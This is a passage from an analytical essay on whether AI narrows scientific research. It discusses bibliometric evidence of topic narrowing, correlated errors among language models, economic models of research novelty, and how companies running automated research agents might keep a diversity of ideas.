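Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics, however. Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that scientists were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

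The most likely explanation the study found is that scientists use AI where there is plenty of data. A topic's popularity and funding priority had almost no relation to how much AI its researchers used.

A 4.63% narrowing is small next to a threefold difference in output. The measure compares samples of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics. If AI helps scientists publish many more papers, they could cover more topics in total even though each sample covers a slightly narrower range. But AI may not have caused the whole difference in output, since productive scientists may also be more likely to adopt it. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI, though they acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

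Their results are also only indirect evidence about automated AI research. They excluded computer science, and most of their data come from before large language models, when people used AI to analyse data but still chose the questions. Lu and colleagues did find attention narrowing in computer science, but they did not test whether using AI tools caused it.

### Similar errors in leading models

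If AI systems chose research questions, the range of questions would depend on how differently the systems reasoned. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

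Those models are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If each model had been right 80% of the time and their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right more than 99% of the time.

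Castellacci and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Song and others compared leading models from four companies. The correlation between any two models' errors in chemistry and physics was above 0.8, and Song and others attribute this to shared training data.

Studies of open-ended work are more relevant than exam results, because research can succeed in many ways while an exam question has one correct answer. Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Wenger and Kenett that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. In AI research, Prime Intellect found that nearly all of the 18 models in its speedrun test had the same good ideas.

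Similar errors do less harm when a company can test every proposal. In the legal test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not reveal which one. In a speedrun, a company could time each model's ideas and keep whichever worked. One unusual model would then be enough to find an improvement that the rest had missed, though testing would not help if all the models overlooked it.

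Trammell accepts that today's AI systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size, and calls this a severe limitation. Copies of Claude Fable 5 could each be as clever as Einstein and still lack variety, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can alter a neural network far more than anyone can alter a brain, so Trammell expects further training to eventually make teams of AI systems more varied than human ones.

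This is plausible but untested, and easy methods may not be enough. Kim and colleagues describe work by Fan Wu and others, who found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it was trained on. Changing the prompt or adding randomness to the output did not solve the problem. Developers may have to train models differently from the start, and some of these models would probably be worse at most tasks.

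Hao and colleagues' results suggest that scientists who follow the crowd into data-rich topics gain citations and faster promotion. Agents have no careers to protect, so a company can assign some of them to unpopular ideas more easily than a scientific community can persuade scientists to pursue them. Whether it would do so depends on how much pressure it is under to produce results quickly.

### Small steps or distant ideas

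Bazzichi and colleagues summarise two 2025 papers in which the economist Joshua Gans models how AI affects the novelty of research. In these models, AI fills in gaps between things that people already know. Limited AI makes work in well-understood areas easier, so scientists choose incremental research. They pursue more novel questions only once AI is capable enough to help with them.

In these models, modestly capable AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find, but very capable AI can slow growth by drawing scientists into novel, distant areas. This spreads their knowledge more thinly and gives later work less to build on.

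In Bazzichi and colleagues' own model, competition produces the opposite order, with distant ideas first and small improvements later. Growth can still rise at the later stage because innovations come more often, and it slows only if their size shrinks faster than their number rises. If each innovation were half as large but companies made three times as many, progress would be 50% faster.

The models differ partly because Gans varies how far AI can reach beyond existing knowledge, while Bazzichi and colleagues vary the share of tasks that AI performs and let companies compete. AI could therefore become more capable of research far from existing knowledge while competition made companies less willing to pay for it. Under some conditions in the second model, companies choose smaller research steps than would be best for society.

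Neither prediction has much evidence behind it yet. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found fits Gans's account of limited AI, but Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold drew biologists towards proteins whose structures had been unavailable. The findings may differ because AI that needs a lot of existing data attracts scientists to subjects that have it, while AI that supplies missing data can make neglected subjects easier to study.

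### When convergence is efficient

Concentrating on an approach that works is often the right decision, because researchers can share tools and compare results. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work can also help scientists replicate results and reach practical solutions sooner. But Lu and colleagues argue that concentrating on one approach can leave researchers with too few alternatives when it stops yielding gains.

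Assigning researchers to alternatives slows the main approach least when researchers duplicate one another's work most. Moving a tenth of the researchers away from the main approach slows it by only about 5% if λ is 0.5, compared with 10% if λ is 1. A company with millions of automated researchers and a low λ could therefore explore many unlikely ideas without slowing its main approach much, as long as the experiments didn't need much compute.

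AI systems could also leave a failing approach faster than people can. Jones found that inventors were becoming less likely to change fields, and a researcher who does change may need years of study. A company could reassign all its agents within days. It could also store the code and results of an abandoned approach so that agents could resume it decades later. In a human field, the people who understood the approach might be gone by then.

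However, stored results cover only what someone has tried. If agents that think alike never try an approach, a company would have no results to go back to, and the agents' reports would give it no reason to think anything was missing.
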